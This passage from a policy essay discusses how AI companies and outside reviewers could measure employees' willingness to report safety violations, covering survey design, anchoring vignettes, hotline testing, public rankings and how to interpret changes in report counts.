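Even if every answer is honest, the survey covers only the people who reply. Suppose a company invites 100 people, 60 reply, and 42 of those, or 70%, say they would report the researcher with the missing test scores. If none of the other 40 would report, the true figure for all 100 is 42%, and if all of them would, it is 82%. Weighting the answers by department or seniority can correct for too few replies from engineers, for example, but not for frightened people being less likely to reply than their colleagues in the same department.

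A refusal to take part isn't necessarily a sign of fear. In a survey in Bangladesh, 63% of the workers whom researchers tried to recruit completed it. Most of the rest never answered the phone, and 96% of those who did answer agreed to take part. A company can learn from recording why people drop out. If staff answer the questions about rules but stop at the one about retaliation, the company should treat that as a finding. The host should count such gaps, publish the response rate, and offer a "prefer not to answer" option so that people don't choose the middle of the scale to avoid answering.

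The company can invite everyone because it has a staff list. An outside organization usually has to rely on volunteers, as the AI Whistleblower Initiative does, so it can't calculate a response rate.

### When a "4" means different things

Respondents may also use the same scale differently. One engineer might rate her own willingness to report at 4 because she would report almost anything, while another might choose 4 because he would probably report if his manager seemed receptive. The problem is worse if whole offices or professions differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale.

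King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, propose a remedy called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate several invented people on the same scale they use for themselves. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings show how people use the scale. After asking about the missing test scores, a survey might describe three colleagues:

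- Ana would raise the problem even if it cost her the job.
- Ben would raise it unless he expected a worse performance review.
- Chloe would raise it only if somebody else had done so first.

Suppose one respondent rates her own willingness at 4, Ana's at 5, Ben's at 4 and Chloe's at 2. A second rates his own at 3, Ana's at 4, Ben's at 2 and Chloe's at 1. The first respondent gives herself the higher score, but she puts herself level with Ben, while the second puts himself between Ben and Ana. After the correction, the second respondent ranks as more willing.

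*Anchoring Vignettes (2009)*, King's guide to the method, discusses the two assumptions the correction depends on: people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to the invented colleagues, and everyone understands the descriptions in the same way. Social desirability bias breaks the first assumption, because someone may overrate his own courage while judging Ben's strictly. Anchoring therefore makes honest answers more comparable but doesn't stop people from flattering themselves.

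*Anchoring vignette*, a University of Illinois dissertation using three samples from China and the United States, found that the corrected data were worse when people understood the descriptions differently. The method also reduced bias less than forced-choice questions did. A forced-choice version might ask staff whether they would be more likely to tell the researcher to file all four scores or to tell a manager, so that they can't simply give themselves a high mark.

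### Who should run it?

A company running its own survey can invite everyone, write scenarios that fit its rules and act on the results. But it is also the organization staff have most reason to fear, and it can drop a survey that produces bad news. After its Watts Bar plant had poor results in 2013, TVA changed survey firms and could no longer compare its results with the rest of the nuclear industry's. A company should therefore commit in advance to keeping the same core questions and host for several years.

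A non-profit is more independent but has no staff list and no power to make a company respond. A regulator could require every large developer to take part and ask identical questions, which would make the results much easier to compare. However, some employees would worry that an honest answer might start an investigation, and others might use their answers to ask for one.

An outside reviewer might be a good compromise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an independent party could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The candidates include accounting firms, law firms and organizations that evaluate AI models, and the paper suggests combining an accounting firm with technical experts. Among other sources, a reviewer could use interviews with employees, who sometimes reveal problems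 they have kept from senior management, but Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may also censor themselves. A survey before the interviews would let people raise concerns without having to do so face to face, and would show the reviewer which departments to visit.

The reviewer would still normally work for the company, which may not rehire someone who criticizes it. A board committee could reduce this pressure by choosing the reviewer and receiving the results directly.

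### Should anyone publish a ranking?

Outsiders could learn things from public scores that they can't learn from company documents. Job applicants could avoid a company whose staff are afraid to speak up, and legislators could see whether legal protections were working. Executives would also find it harder to ignore a bad result. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six developers on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems and finds that none publishes evidence of how well its system works. It calls for evidence such as anonymous surveys of whether staff know about and trust the system. Companies in other industries already publish related figures. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

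Ranking companies by their survey scores would change the answers. Employees who own shares would have a financial reason to make their company look good, and managers would have a reason to coach their staff. Coaching could raise a company's score without making anyone more willing to report, and a rival that didn't coach its staff would rank lower.

A manager could coach a team without threatening anyone, for example by reminding them a week before the survey how seriously the company takes safety. The harmless first case in the draft questionnaire would detect some of this coaching. The host could also keep a few scenarios secret and replace them each year, but people would soon describe them to colleagues.

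Even without coaching, companies' scores would often be too close to rank, but a league table would rank them anyway. If 62% of 200 respondents at one company and 58% of 200 at another say they would report a violation, the margin of error on the four-point difference is nearly ten points.

Publicly ranking companies by their scores seems a poor way to start, because nobody yet knows whether the scores correspond to conduct at AI companies, and public pressure could distort them before researchers find out. A company could instead publish the questions, the response rate, the broad findings and what it changed as a result, and give fuller figures to its board, reviewer and regulator. Homewood and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for compliance reviews, in which the public gets a summary and key outsiders get the details in private. Some companies could describe bad findings vaguely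 in their summaries, so the reviewer should be free to say publicly that a summary is misleading.

### Testing the hotline

Outsiders can check some parts of a reporting system without asking staff anything. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) sent messages to the hotlines of nearly 250 randomly chosen large US companies. Each company received four over two months, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. He wrote them as requests for advice about something that might soon happen, so the company had a reason to reply but too little information to begin a costly investigation.

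Twenty percent of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, an email address that returned messages or a link to the wrong page. Thirteen percent discouraged people from remaining anonymous in their codes of conduct. These companies were more likely to have recent regulatory violations and signs of weak internal controls. Yet more than 90% of companies replied within two weeks, which is evidence against the common suspicion that hotlines are only for show.

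Soltes did not answer the companies' follow-up questions, so he couldn't see whether they would have investigated properly or protected the person who wrote. His results also come only from large companies, which are more likely to have staff dedicated to the work.

A similar test would suit AI companies. OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports within two business days, and a tester could check whether it does. The tester could also ask about rerunning a dangerous-capability test to see whether the person who replies understands the problem. The board could commission the hotline test, which would avoid some of the legal risk that Soltes faced from misleading companies. But people who know about violations may not trust even a hotline that answers every message promptly, and so may never use it. Only staff can say whether this is happening.

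### When the number of reports rises

AIWI warns that a low number of internal reports isn't necessarily good. It cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits, perhaps because reports let managers fix problems early. But the study doesn't show that extra reports prevent fines, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

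In the Bangladeshi factories, internal reports had revealed only about a quarter of the sexual harassment. Boudreau and colleagues calculate from the direct answers that the manufacturer would have known about harassment of 1.87% of its workers, while the estimate of actual harassment from the garbled answers is 7.7%. The direct answers alone make the internal channels look more effective than they were, because 68% of the workers who disclosed harassment when asked directly said they had already reported it through one. People who will tell an interviewer directly are probably also the most willing to tell their employer.

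Suppose an AI company with 1,000 employees receives 20 safety reports one year and 30 the next. Staff may have noticed no more violations than before but become more willing to report them, which would be good news. Or the number of people who noticed a violation may have risen from 50 to 75, which could mean more violations or better monitoring.

A survey could help by asking staff, with garbling, whether they noticed a violation in the past year and whether they told someone with the authority to act. Scenario answers would add indirect evidence. If staff became more willing to report, thought their peers were more willing too, and expected better treatment for reporting in the second year than in the first, greater trust would be a more likely explanation for the extra reports. If these answers stayed the same, the company should look harder for new violations.

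The survey may not be precise enough to detect a modest change from one year to the next. In a company of 1,000, an increase from 50 people to 75 is a rise from 5% of staff to 7.5%. If 300 people answered a direct question each year, the margin of error on that 2.5-point difference would be more than three points, and garbling (randomly changing some answers to protect respondents) would widen it.

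The content of the reports can also help show whether a rise in reporting comes from greater trust or more violations. When trust improves, people may report old incidents they had kept to themselves, so many of the extra reports would concern events from before the rise. More people might also give their names or mention minor problems. If most of the extra reports are about serious, recent events, and investigators confirm as large a share of reports as before, the company probably has more violations.
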